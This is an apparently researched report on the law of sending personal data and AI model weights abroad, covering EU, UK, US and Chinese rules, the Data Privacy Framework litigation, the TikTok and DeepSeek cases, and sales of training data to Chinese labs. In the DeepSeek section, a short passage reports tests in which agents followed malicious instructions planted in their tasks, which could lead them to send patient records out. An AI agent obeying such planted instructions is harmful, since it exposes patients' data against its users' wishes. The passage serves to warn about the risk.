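Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 patients' letters, one per patient, and testers get it to reproduce three of them with names and diagnoses. The testers also try letters the model has never seen and recover none, so coincidence is unlikely. The table assumes that copyright protects the letters and, for the US rule, that the patients are American.

| Approach | Likely result for the weights | Reason |
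|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | Not personal data | Only the outputs relate to patients |
| EDPB | Personal data, if extraction takes reasonable effort | The risk must be insignificant for every patient |
| VISCHER | Depends on the use | Some users are much more likely to enter a revealing prompt |
| *EDPS v SRB* | Probably personal data for the recipient | The letters include names |
| Munich court | Copies of three letters | Users can retrieve the text |
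| London court | Unclear | The court considered a model with no stored works |
| US data rule | Probably not a sale of bulk data | Three records are far too few |

The three letters are only 0.03% of the total, which would look reassuring in a report on average memorisation. Under the EDPB's test, the three patients whose diagnoses can be extracted still count, regardless of the other 9,997. The small number does matter under the US rule, which covers access to data in bulk.

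The answer under European law could depend on how much effort extraction takes. A curious employee with the weights could retrieve a letter in an afternoon if it appears once in 1,000 attempts, but nobody will retrieve one that appears once in 10²¹. The EDPB's approach accounts for this difference better than Hamburg's, which leads to the same answer in both cases.

The company could delete the three letters and train again, but the new model might memorise others. It could also keep the weights in Europe and block the three answers, which would reduce the risk without making the weights anonymous. If it wants to send the weights to Virginia and cannot show that the remaining letters are safe, it should use the same legal safeguards as for the letters.

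## European rules on sending personal data abroad

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the legal safeguards for personal data in the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which together form the European Economic Area (EEA). Personal data may leave the EEA only if the people it describes keep "essentially equivalent" protection. An organisation that wants to send patients' letters abroad, or a model whose weights count as personal data, must first establish whether doing so counts as a transfer under the GDPR.

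### From transfer to safeguard

The GDPR does not define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023) set three conditions for one. The sender must be subject to the GDPR for what it is doing with the data, it must send the data or make them available to another organisation, and that organisation must be outside the EEA. A sender subject to the GDPR therefore makes a transfer if it lets a support company's engineer in Singapore view a personal record on screen, or gives that company the password to a file of personal data.

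If there is a transfer, the next step is to check whether the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision for the destination. This means the Commission considers the country's protection essentially equivalent to the EU's, so data can go there without further safeguards. Japan, Switzerland and the UK have one, but China does not. According to Freshfields' *Rising risks and shifting rules for international data transfers*, only 9.2% of people outside the EEA live under a full or partial decision.

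For other countries, the sender needs one of the GDPR's transfer tools. Most senders use standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote and which both sender and recipient sign. The clauses need no regulator's approval unless the parties change them or add something that contradicts them. A multinational group can instead adopt binding corporate rules, which cover transfers between its own companies and need regulators' approval.

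Certification is the newest option. In 2026 the EDPB extended the Europrivacy certification scheme to recipients outside the EEA, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). Auditors check the recipient, which must also make binding commitments to protect the data. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when a patient gives explicit consent, but they suit a single referral to a foreign clinic better than a daily flow of letters.

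A contract does not bind the government of the recipient's country, so the sender has to examine whether local law and practice would stop the contract from protecting the data, for example by giving the police or intelligence agencies more access than is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Lawyers call this a transfer impact assessment. A hospital may have to assess another country's surveillance law, which takes the Commission's specialists years. Freshfields reports that an expert group advising the Commission called these assessments "burdensome, costly and time-consuming".

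If local law is a problem, the sender can look for extra measures that fix the problem. If it finds none, it must not start the transfer. If it finds none and the transfer is already under way, it must stop and have the recipient return or destroy the data. The sender must also repeat the assessment from time to time, because foreign laws change.

### When encryption is enough

The EDPB's *Recommendations 01/2020* (2021) examine seven situations in which a foreign government has excessive powers and identify effective technical measures for five of them.

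| Situation | Effective measure? | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted backup stored abroad | Yes | Only the sender, or someone it trusts in the EEA or an equivalent country, holds the keys |
| Pseudonymised records sent for research | Yes | Foreign authorities cannot identify anyone, even with what they already know |
| Data crossing a network | Yes | The encryption withstands the authorities' technical resources |
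| Records sent to a foreign doctor or lawyer | Yes | Local law protects the recipient's data and keys from the authorities |
| Data split between companies in different countries | Yes | The governments do not cooperate to put the pieces together |
| Cloud service that has to read the data | No | None found |
| Foreign company using readable data for shared business purposes | No | None found |

A hospital can therefore keep an encrypted copy of its letters in almost any country, provided that the cloud company never gets the key. The encryption also has to last as long as the letters remain sensitive. The EDPB warned in 2021 that a government could store encrypted data until it was able to decrypt it, and singled out the public-key methods then in common use. If the data key for a backup of patients' letters is wrapped only with an elliptic-curve method, the backup now looks hard to defend.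 Wrapping the key with a post-quantum method, or never sending it abroad, would meet the condition better.

An AI service that answers prompts belongs in the sixth row, because an ordinary model can only process a prompt that is unencrypted. The EDPB said it was "incapable of envisioning an effective technical measure" for a service like this. TLS and encrypted disks do not help if the service has the keys. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, and companies subject to it may have to hand over their keys as well as the data.

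This rule applies only if the destination's law is excessive and affects the transfer in practice, so it does not amount to a ban on foreign AI services. A sender relying on an adequacy decision doesn't have to assess either condition.

Multi-party computation fits the fifth row only if the servers are in different countries, which is the slowest way to run it. It must also withstand a server that breaks the protocol, not just one that inspects its own share.

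### What confidential computing changes

The recommendations did not rule out that future technology could do the work "without requiring access in the clear". Homomorphic encryption clearly qualifies but is too slow for a chatbot. Confidential computing arguably qualifies too, because if a government demanded a prompt, the company could hand over only encrypted memory.

The EDPB judges encryption by whether it can withstand the resources of a state. A government that can order a company to hand over its data may also be able to order it to open a server and attack the memory. A provider could also comply by changing its own software, and attestation would reveal the change only to customers who check it. It is unclear whether a company "controls" data under American disclosure law if it would have to break into its own hardware to read the data.

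For these reasons, confidential computing on an American company's servers adds useful protection, but it is a weak basis on its own for a transfer that would otherwise be unlawful. The case for relying on it is stronger if a European company owns the servers and an American developer supplies only the model. A US order to the developer would not give anyone physical access to the servers, though the customer would still need to check the developer's code.

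### Two failed agreements with the United States

The Commission's decision on the United States matters more to users of the leading AI services than any other, since most of those services are American. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier decisions on the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance that fell short of European standards for privacy and redress.

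The 2020 judgment, known as *Schrems II*, left standard contractual clauses valid but required senders to check whether the recipient could honour them. The transfer impact assessment comes from this requirement. Meta continued to send Facebook users' data to the United States under the clauses, and in May 2023 the Irish regulator fined it €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine at the time.

In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited signals intelligence to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also provided for a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. On that basis, the Commission adopted a third decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It covers only American companies that publicly commit to privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against those that break that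 commitment. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

### The Latombe case

In September 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed a request by Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, to annul the framework. Latombe had argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect Europeans' data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court held that judicial review after collection was sufficient (Frankfurt Kurnit, *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*). It also rejected his complaints about data security and automated decisions, because American protection does not have to be identical to Europe's (Clifford Chance, *Transatlantic data transfers*, 2025).

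Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31, 2025. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

1. The rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent.
2. An executive order is not the kind of law that can establish a proper tribunal.
3. Bulk collection needs approval in advance.
4. The president can secretly add to the purposes for which agencies collect data in bulk.

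The second ground looks like a problem for the Commission even if the review court works well, because a later president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval. The appeal was still pending in November 2026, and the framework remained in force.

### The ruling on the Federal Trade Commission

Another problem arose on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president had dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without giving a reason that the law recognised, and the court held that Congress could not restrict his power to do so.

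The GDPR requires the European Commission to consider whether a country has an independent data protection regulator. In the letter *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, EDPB chair Talus (2026) pointed out to the Commission that its decision on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework explicitly relies on US Federal Trade Commission members being protected from dismissal. Talus asked the Commission to assess whether the framework still works as intended.

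American and European officials say it does. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, told a conference in November that the FTC can still enforce companies' promises, and that complaints reach the agency only after several other remedies have failed. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access to data, and does not affect standard clauses. Duball reported that the Commission was still assessing the situation.

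Greenstein's answer addresses whether the FTC will act, but not whether it is independent. A regulator can be active and effective even if the president is free to dismiss its members. Verfassungsblog (2026) concludes that oversight cannot be remotely comparable to the European standard while the president has this power. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, say more cautiously that the Supreme Court's ruling could make annulment more likely.

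Lawyers also disagree about whether the ruling applies to the review court. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter from the organisation Schrems founded, argues that the ruling makes all independent executive authorities unconstitutional. An opinion article, IAPP's *Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress mechanism*, rejects that conclusion. The review court does differ from the FTC, because Congress protected the FTC's commissioners from removal, whereas the executive branch set up the review court and limited its own power to remove the judges. But the executive branch can also reverse those decisions.

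Schrems was preparing another challenge in August. If he won, the effect on companies would depend on the court's reasons. They could switch to standard clauses if the court objected only to the FTC, but an objection to American surveillance would apply to the clauses too. An AI service that has to read its customers' data would then be back in the situation for which the EDPB found no effective measure.

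### American orders for data held in Europe

American courts can order companies to hand over data stored in Europe. In 2013 Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin, arguing that a US warrant did not apply there. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider subject to US jurisdiction to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data are stored. Investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of messages, so this power is much narrower than FISA's section 702. The Act does not require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' data.

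Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is normally enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. An American provider can therefore receive an order in the United States that its European subsidiary may not lawfully obey. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director, Anton Carniaux, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

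Cloud companies sell several products that they present as answers to this problem.

| Arrangement | What it prevents | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| American provider's European region | Routine storage in the United States | Orders to the parent company; access by support staff abroad |
| Keys held outside the provider's systems | The provider handing over readable stored files | Disclosure of prompts while a model is reading them |
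| American-owned "sovereign" cloud with European staff | Everyday access from abroad | Orders to the parent, if it still has legal or technical control |
| European-owned cloud running American software | Orders that depend on an American parent's control | Flaws or back doors in the software; orders to an operator with its own US business |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026, belongs in the third row. S3NS, a Thales-controlled French company that runs Google's software, belongs in the fourth. *Cross-Border Data Transfers for AI Development Post-Schrems II*, a master's thesis by Virtanen (2025), examines Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, a commitment to keep European customers' data in the region. The thesis finds that this commitment reduces but does not remove the need for contractual protection against foreign disclosure orders.

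The term "customer-managed keys" can be misleading, because if the key is held in the provider's own key service, the provider's systems can use it until the customer revokes it. The provider has to request access from the customer only if the key is held outside those systems, in which case an AI service must make that request every time it processes a stored letter.

### What a European region covers

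An AI provider that advertises European data residency may mean only that it stores chats in Europe. The model could still run on another continent, and staff elsewhere could read conversations that a safety filter has flagged. In 2025, the major providers' terms differed even between products from the same company.

| Service | Stored data | Where the model runs | Abuse review |
|---|---|---|---|
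| Microsoft Azure OpenAI, "global" setting | Chosen region | Possibly any region | Staff in the EEA, for resources created there |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI, EU or single-region setting | Chosen region | EU or the chosen region | Staff in the EEA |
| OpenAI API, European project | None kept, with limited exceptions | Europe | Little stored text to review |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, European residency | Europe | No European guarantee at launch | No European guarantee at launch |
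| Amazon Bedrock, EU setting | Chosen region | EU | Automated |

The difference between the first two rows can be a single menu option, and companies often make the global setting cheaper or give it newer models first. An engineer who selects it to save money could start sending patients' letters abroad without anyone at the hospital deciding to do so. Providers also change these terms frequently, so a customer's contract should specify where inference, storage and human review take place.

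### The TikTok fine

In the largest recent case about transfers to China, TikTok let staff there open European users' data remotely, without moving a database to China. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission fined it €530 million and ordered it to suspend the transfers within six months unless it brought them into line with the GDPR. PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal* divides the fine into €485 million for failing to ensure adequate protection and €45 million for not telling users properly. TikTok's privacy policy of October 2021 had not named China as a destination.

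TikTok had to show that Chinese law gave the data equivalent protection, and the regulator decided that it had not. The regulator did not have to prove that the Chinese government had looked at anyone's data. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company whose engineers in China could open European users' prompts, even if the company stored every prompt in Europe.

According to Irish Legal News' *High Court*, the appeal automatically suspended payment of the fines but not the other orders. TikTok said that cutting off its Chinese staff would cost billions. The High Court put those orders on hold in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary. RTÉ reported that the Irish Supreme Court agreed in April 2026.

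In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. But according to Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision*, the regulator had wrongly refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and had failed to explain why TikTok's new privacy measures, called Project Clover, did not justify a different order. These measures included pseudonymisation. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* reported that the judgment left the €530 million fine in place and sent the suspension order back to the regulator. TikTok could still make the transfers more than a year after the original decision.

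Such delays are common. The Irish regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A company doesn't have to pay until a court confirms its fine. For a large company, an order to stop a transfer can be a greater threat than the fine, which may explain why TikTok fought so hard to have the order suspended.

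Regulators have also acted on transfers to countries other than China. The Dutch authority fined MLU, which ran the Yango taxi app, €100 million for sending Norwegian and Finnish users' data, including precise locations and scans of driving licences, to Russia. MLU says it stored the data in the EU in encrypted and pseudonymised form, and it can appeal. Ecovis' account suggests that a court's decision would depend largely on whether anyone in Russia could read the data.

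### DeepSeek's app and its weights

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Italy's regulator banned the chatbot within 72 hours. Authorities in 13 European jurisdictions opened investigations, according to Christakis's *DeepSeek and the China data question*. DeepSeek stored users' chats in China and at first said that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content and urged them to remove it from their stores, but both declined. Italy's ban was still in force a year after it began, but DeepSeek had not moved European users' data out of China.

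Berlin's regulator based its complaint about DeepSeek on the rules for transfers, but Christakis doubts that they apply. A person who types a question into DeepSeek's app gives her data directly to a company in China, so no organisation covered by the GDPR sends it there. The EDPB discusses an almost identical example, in which a woman in Rome orders a dress from a foreign website, and concludes that there is no transfer. DeepSeek still has to follow the rest of the GDPR because it offers its service to people in Europe. It must have a lawful reason to use their data, keep the data secure and tell them what it does with it.

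This reading of the guidelines is sound, but it has an odd result. The transfer rules do not protect a patient's medical history if she sends it straight to China herself, but they would if her hospital sent it for her. They would also apply if a doctor pasted a patient's letter into the app for work, because the hospital is responsible for the letter. The hospital would then need standard contractual clauses, an assessment of Chinese law and an effective extra measure, and the EDPB knows of no such measure for a service that has to read the text.

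DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. A European hospital can download them and run the model on its own servers, where the prompts and answers stay. Because no patient data goes to China, the transfer rules don't apply, whatever Chinese law says about access to data.

Running a model locally does not change the model itself. In tests that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published in October 2025, agents built on locally run DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Such instructions could trick an agent with access to patients' records and the internet into sending records out. Christakis also notes that DeepSeek's official setup required users to allow the model's own Python code to run. A hospital should check that code and block the server's outside connections, since a model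 that only summarises letters does not need them.

### The British test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the test for transfers. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, requires protection abroad to be "not materially lower" than in the UK. Ministers use this test to approve countries, and organisations use it when they rely on standard clauses.

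The words suggest a looser standard than "essentially equivalent", since a difference can exist without being material. For example, a British hospital might accept a country whose regulator is less independent if patients there have other good remedies. Freshfields thought it unclear whether the new test would change decisions in practice. The act also replaces a review every four years with continuous monitoring, so ministers can withdraw an approval whenever circumstances change.

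British organisations can send data to American companies that have joined a UK extension of the Data Privacy Framework. A judgment of the EU's Court of Justice would not bind the UK, so this route could remain lawful even if the court struck down the EU's. But the UK has a reason not to diverge too far from EU rules. The Commission could withdraw the adequacy decision under which European companies send data to Britain if Britain became an easy way to pass Europeans' data to countries the EU does not trust to protect it.

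### A German hospital and a Frankfurt data centre

Suppose a German hospital wants to use an American company's model to summarise patients' letters. It signs a contract with the company's Irish subsidiary and chooses the Frankfurt region. Sending a letter to Frankfurt is not a transfer, even though the subsidiary has an American parent, because both the subsidiary and the server are in the EU. The hospital must still choose a provider that offers sufficient guarantees, which includes considering what the US government could demand.

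Whether a transfer happens later depends on the details of the service.

| What happens to the letter | Transfer? | What the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| The Irish subsidiary processes it in Frankfurt, and nobody outside the EEA can open it | No | An ordinary data-processing contract |
| The US parent's staff review it after a filter flags it | Yes | The parent's membership of the Data Privacy Framework, or standard clauses and an assessment |
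| Frankfurt is busy, so the parent's servers in Virginia answer the prompt | Yes | The same |
| A support contractor in a country without an adequacy decision opens it | Yes | Standard clauses, an assessment and probably extra measures |
| The subsidiary gives it to US authorities | Yes | A lawful basis under the GDPR, which the US order alone does not provide |

German health law is stricter than the GDPR here. Section 393 of the fifth book of the Social Code lets hospitals process health data in a cloud only in Germany, elsewhere in the EEA, in Switzerland, or in a country with an adequacy decision. The cloud service also needs a security audit under a German government standard. Standard clauses therefore cannot make the fourth arrangement lawful if the contractor's work counts as cloud processing. If the Court of Justice annulled the framework, the clauses could not make the second or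 third arrangement lawful either, and the hospital would have to end both. A company using the same service for ordinary customer letters could still try to rely on the clauses.

The hospital can avoid most of these problems by keeping inference, storage, support and abuse review inside the EEA and turning off any global routing. No setting can rule out the problem in the last row, but a zero-retention contract would leave few old letters to hand over. The hospital can also replace names and dates of birth with codes before sending a letter, then restore them in the summary. A disclosed letter would then reveal less, but it would not be anonymous.

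If the hospital considers that remaining risk unacceptable, it can run an open model on its own servers or use a provider with no American parent. The best open models are some months behind the best commercial ones, so the summaries may be worse, but a model that is a few months old is probably good enough for summarising letters. A hospital that runs its own servers also has to secure them, and for many hospitals it is harder to judge whether their staff can do that as well as a large cloud company can.

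## Rules that keep bulk data inside the United States, China and other countries

European law lets a patient's letter go abroad if her data keep equivalent protection there. The US and Chinese governments also worry about what a rival government could do with data on a large part of their population. Their rules therefore depend heavily on who receives the data and how many people the data describe, and a patient's consent is often not enough to make a transfer lawful.

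### Who and what the American rule covers

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program (28 CFR Part 202) took effect in April 2025, except for some audit and reporting duties that took effect that October. The department's *Data Security* describes the rules as "effectively export controls" on Americans' sensitive data. It lists AI development, espionage and surveillance among the ways a hostile state could use the data.

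The program names six "countries of concern": Russia, China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. It restricts deals with their governments and with "covered persons". A company is a covered person if it has its legal seat or main office in one of these countries, or if these countries or other covered persons own at least half of it. A foreigner of any nationality is a covered person if she lives in one of these countries or works for one of their governments or for a covered company. A French engineer living in Shanghai is therefore covered, but a Chinese engineer working for a French company in Paris is not, unless the Justice Department designates him by name.

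For most data, the program applies only above a certain volume.

| Data about Americans | Applies to data on more than |
|---|---|
| Genomes | 100 people |
| Other "omic" data, such as a person's full set of proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as faces in a recognition system | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
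| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

A company has to add up everything it provides to the same recipient over 12 months, so it cannot avoid the limit by sending 12,000 patients' letters in two batches. If a dataset mixes several kinds of data, the lowest limit applies to all of it. The rules cover any amount of data that a seller markets as describing government staff, and any amount of location data from certain sensitive sites.

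The American program counts anonymised and encrypted data the same way as other data. European law lets a hospital send its letters anywhere once they are truly anonymised, but the American program still applies to them because a foreign intelligence service may be able to identify people by combining the letters with other data it holds. Health records from a large population could also be useful for training a model, even without names.

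### Prohibited and restricted deals

The program prohibits "data brokerage" (selling data, licensing access to data, or making a similar deal) with covered persons. This ban can apply to licensing a chatbot that reproduces its training data. The program also prohibits any deal that gives a covered person access to bulk genomes or other bulk omic data, or to human samples from which a laboratory could derive such data.

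Contracts with suppliers, employees and investors are "restricted" if they would give a covered person access to other bulk data. An American company can enter into one only if it follows security requirements from CISA. Some are ordinary precautions, such as multi-factor login and access logs. Most importantly, the company must prevent the covered person from seeing data that are identifiable, linkable to a person, or readable with commonly available technology. It can do this by masking the data, adding noise, encrypting them or refusing access. If it encrypts them, it must keep the keys away from covered persons and outside the countries of concern.

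The program therefore still covers deals involving anonymised or encrypted data. Anonymising or encrypting the data can make a restricted deal lawful, but not a prohibited one. The table applies this to an American hospital with letters about 12,000 patients.

| What the hospital wants to do | Result |
|---|---|
| License the letters to a Chinese AI laboratory | Prohibited, even if they are anonymised |
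| License them to a French AI company | Allowed, if the contract bars the company from selling them on to covered persons |
| Store an encrypted backup with a Chinese cloud company | Restricted; allowed if the company cannot get the keys |
| Hire a Chinese company to label the letters | Restricted; the company may see only a version that it cannot link to patients |
| Have a chatbot service in China summarise them | Restricted; hard to do lawfully, because the service has to read them |
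| Run DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own server | Not covered, because no covered person gets the letters |

The Justice Department's program also exempts, among other activities, routine administration within a corporate group, such as payroll, and some clinical research and drug approvals. A separate 2024 law, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces, bars data brokers from selling Americans' identifiable sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It applies to sales of any size, including those too small for the Justice Department's program to cover.

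### Enforcement and private lawsuits

A company that makes restricted deals must have a written compliance programme, undergo an independent audit every year and keep records for ten years. The civil penalty is up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A deliberate violation can bring a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz (2026), in *Act before the notice arrives*, call enforcement active but name no Justice Department penalty or prosecution. They are lawyers who advise companies on such rules, so they have some interest in making the risk sound urgent.

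The cases they do name are private lawsuits against advertising technology companies. Individuals cannot sue under the Data Security Program, so the plaintiffs rely on a federal wiretapping law. That law normally allows a message to be intercepted if one party to it consents, and a website can consent to the advertising software on its own pages. But consent is no defense if the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiffs argue that sending users' data to companies linked to China is such a wrong because it violates the program.

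In June 2026 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss one of these cases, *Baker v. Index Exchange*. The plaintiffs can now demand documents, but the court has not found that the company broke any rule. As of August, a decision on whether to dismiss a similar case against Xandr was pending, and a court had combined another case with wider litigation against Google. If the argument succeeds, plaintiffs could use it against a chatbot company whose website passes users' health questions to an advertiser with Chinese owners.

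### American training data in Chinese models

In 2026 a dispute arose over data that is mostly not about individual people. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *How China Is Turning Data into Capital* (2026) says that leading AI developers have largely exhausted the open web. They now pay specialist companies for new material, such as problems written and solved by doctors, lawyers and programmers. In *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, Hovde (2025) estimates that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on such material.

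Much of the recent demand is for reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model learns by trial and error. An environment might contain a copy of an accounting program, a fictional company's books, a list of tasks and a program that grades the results.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) summarises reporting by Forbes and the newsletter ChinaTalk. Forbes reported that China's six largest AI laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. That averages about $83 million each, a twelfth of Hovde's figure for a leading laboratory. The estimate covers all kinds of data labelling and is second-hand, from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. ChinaTalk named nine companies, including Mercor, Surge AI and Turing, and said it had seen data indicating that Mercor sold programming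 environments to Alibaba. The evidence varied between companies, and ChinaTalk did not establish that all nine sold environments.

Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's chief executive has confirmed the company has Chinese clients but says they account for under 1% of revenue. He denies the accusation that Mercor helps them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Chinese clients' share of revenue may grow. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win Chinese developers as customers.

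Some of Mercor's loudest critics are its competitors, including the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, Fenkell (2026) says Scale has turned down revenue rather than sell to Chinese laboratories. Scale also sells to the US military and would benefit if government contractors had to refuse such sales.

### The case for stopping the sales

*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington controls the chips behind models such as China's Kimi K3 but ignores the data used to train them, and that existing law is enough to stop sales of American training data to China. In October, *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (Christensen, 2026) covered the CASE report, which warned that the sales put national security and American technological leadership at risk. A month later, a joint report by the House Homeland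 Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

Mercor's own figures suggest that the data are valuable. Its specialists wrote 1,928 tasks and used them to train Qwen3.5, an open Alibaba model. On 480 separate tasks, the model's first-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Mercor was advertising its product, and the result does not show that the model improved at other kinds of work. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge AI sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments played a major role in improving two of their models.

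The government could use export law against some of the sales. Zhipu, known internationally as Z.ai, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, so American companies generally need a licence to send it software or technology. An unpublished environment is software, so sending one from the United States to Zhipu probably needs a licence already. This requirement does not apply to laboratories that are not on the list, and it may not cover work by staff outside the United States.

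The president could also restrict training data as a category, without new legislation, by using the same emergency powers that support the Justice Department's Data Security Program. Those powers do not cover "informational materials", such as books and films, and a seller could argue that a dataset falls under that exception. The program limits the exception to expressive material. On that reading, a simulated accounting program would be easier to restrict than a collection of essays.

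King's *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants to deny government contracts to companies that help Chinese firms with military links. This would avoid most of the legal difficulties. It might work without a formal ban, because American customers matter far more to these companies than Chinese ones do. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety in AI devt* (2026) notes that one of them earned only about 2% of its second-quarter revenue in China.

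### The case against a ban

That article, in a Chinese state newspaper, treats the pressure on American companies as a sign of anxiety. A more practical objection is that Chinese laboratories could get similar data elsewhere, and an American ban would give Chinese data companies more customers. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was in talks to raise about $300 million, reportedly with Alibaba as lead investor. Huxiu puts the Chinese industry six months to a year behind Silicon Valley's.

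Chinese laboratories also produce much of their own data. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in bayesiansapien (2026), found that they often prefer to build environments themselves because the data on sale are relatively poor. But the $500 million spent each year suggests that purchased data are not easy to replace. Forbes reported that ready-made data may save the laboratories time they would otherwise spend testing different approaches to training.

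A ban would therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories for a while, though nobody has published an estimate of how much. The argument is stronger for controlling environments that teach a model to attack computer systems or work with dangerous organisms, where even a short delay could be worthwhile. ChinaTalk raised this risk but did not establish that American companies had sold any such environments to China.

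Stopping data sales would not prevent theft. According to Huxiu, Mercor suffered a four-terabyte data breach in 2026, and Meta then paused its work with the company. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* warns that such breaches could reduce the advantage American laboratories get from specialised data.

### Why a rule on personal data may miss these sales

The Data Security Program applies to data about people. Its definition of sensitive personal data excludes trade secrets unrelated to an individual. The accounting environment contains an invented company with invented customers, so Mercor could sell it to Alibaba without crossing any of the program's thresholds. Even if each of the 1,928 tasks named a different author and gave a passport number, the data would cover about 2% of the 100,000 people needed to reach the threshold.

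Some training data describe real people. Huxiu reports that Chinese laboratories will pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a full recording of a work task. The program would prohibit an American company from selling these laboratories recordings of doctors handling more than 10,000 patients' files. If the company replaced the patients with invented ones, the program would not apply, and the recordings might be just as useful for training a model.

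### China's three export routes

China also restricts outgoing data. Cory (2026) told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's data rules are part of a sustained, state-directed strategy rather than a collection of separate policies. The commission's own paper describes a wider effort to protect the data China holds while acquiring as much foreign data as possible.

Unlike the American program, the Chinese rules cover exports to every country. They generally require official permission or paperwork, and they ban few transfers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, relaxed them in March 2024. What a company must do now depends on what it has exported since January 1 of the current year.

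| Data exported | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| "Important data", in any amount | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data of more than 1 million people | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data of 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Ordinary personal data of 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data of fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
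| Ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people | None of the three |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and large banks, need a security assessment to export any personal data, unless an exemption applies.

In a security assessment, the company first examines the risks itself, then asks the CAC for approval. The CAC considers why the data must leave, how well the recipient protects it and what the destination's law allows. Approval lasts three years. A company using the standard contract signs the CAC's text with the recipient and files it with the local regulator, together with a privacy assessment. Under certification, which has had its own detailed rules since January 2026, an approved body checks the company instead. This may suit a multinational that moves data between its own offices every day.

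A company can send data abroad without using any of these routes if the data are needed for a contract with the person, such as a flight or hotel booking, or for managing its employees under lawful workplace rules. It can also bring foreigners' data into China, process the data there and send the data out again, provided that it adds no personal or important data from China. Free-trade zones can publish lists of the data that still need a procedure, and companies there can export all other data without one.

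"Important data" are data that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if someone leaked or altered them. They need not be about people; detailed maps or figures on energy supplies could qualify. The definition is vague, but since 2024 a company need not treat its data as important for a security assessment unless an authority has told the company that the data are important or has published a description that fits them.

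### Training on Chinese users' data

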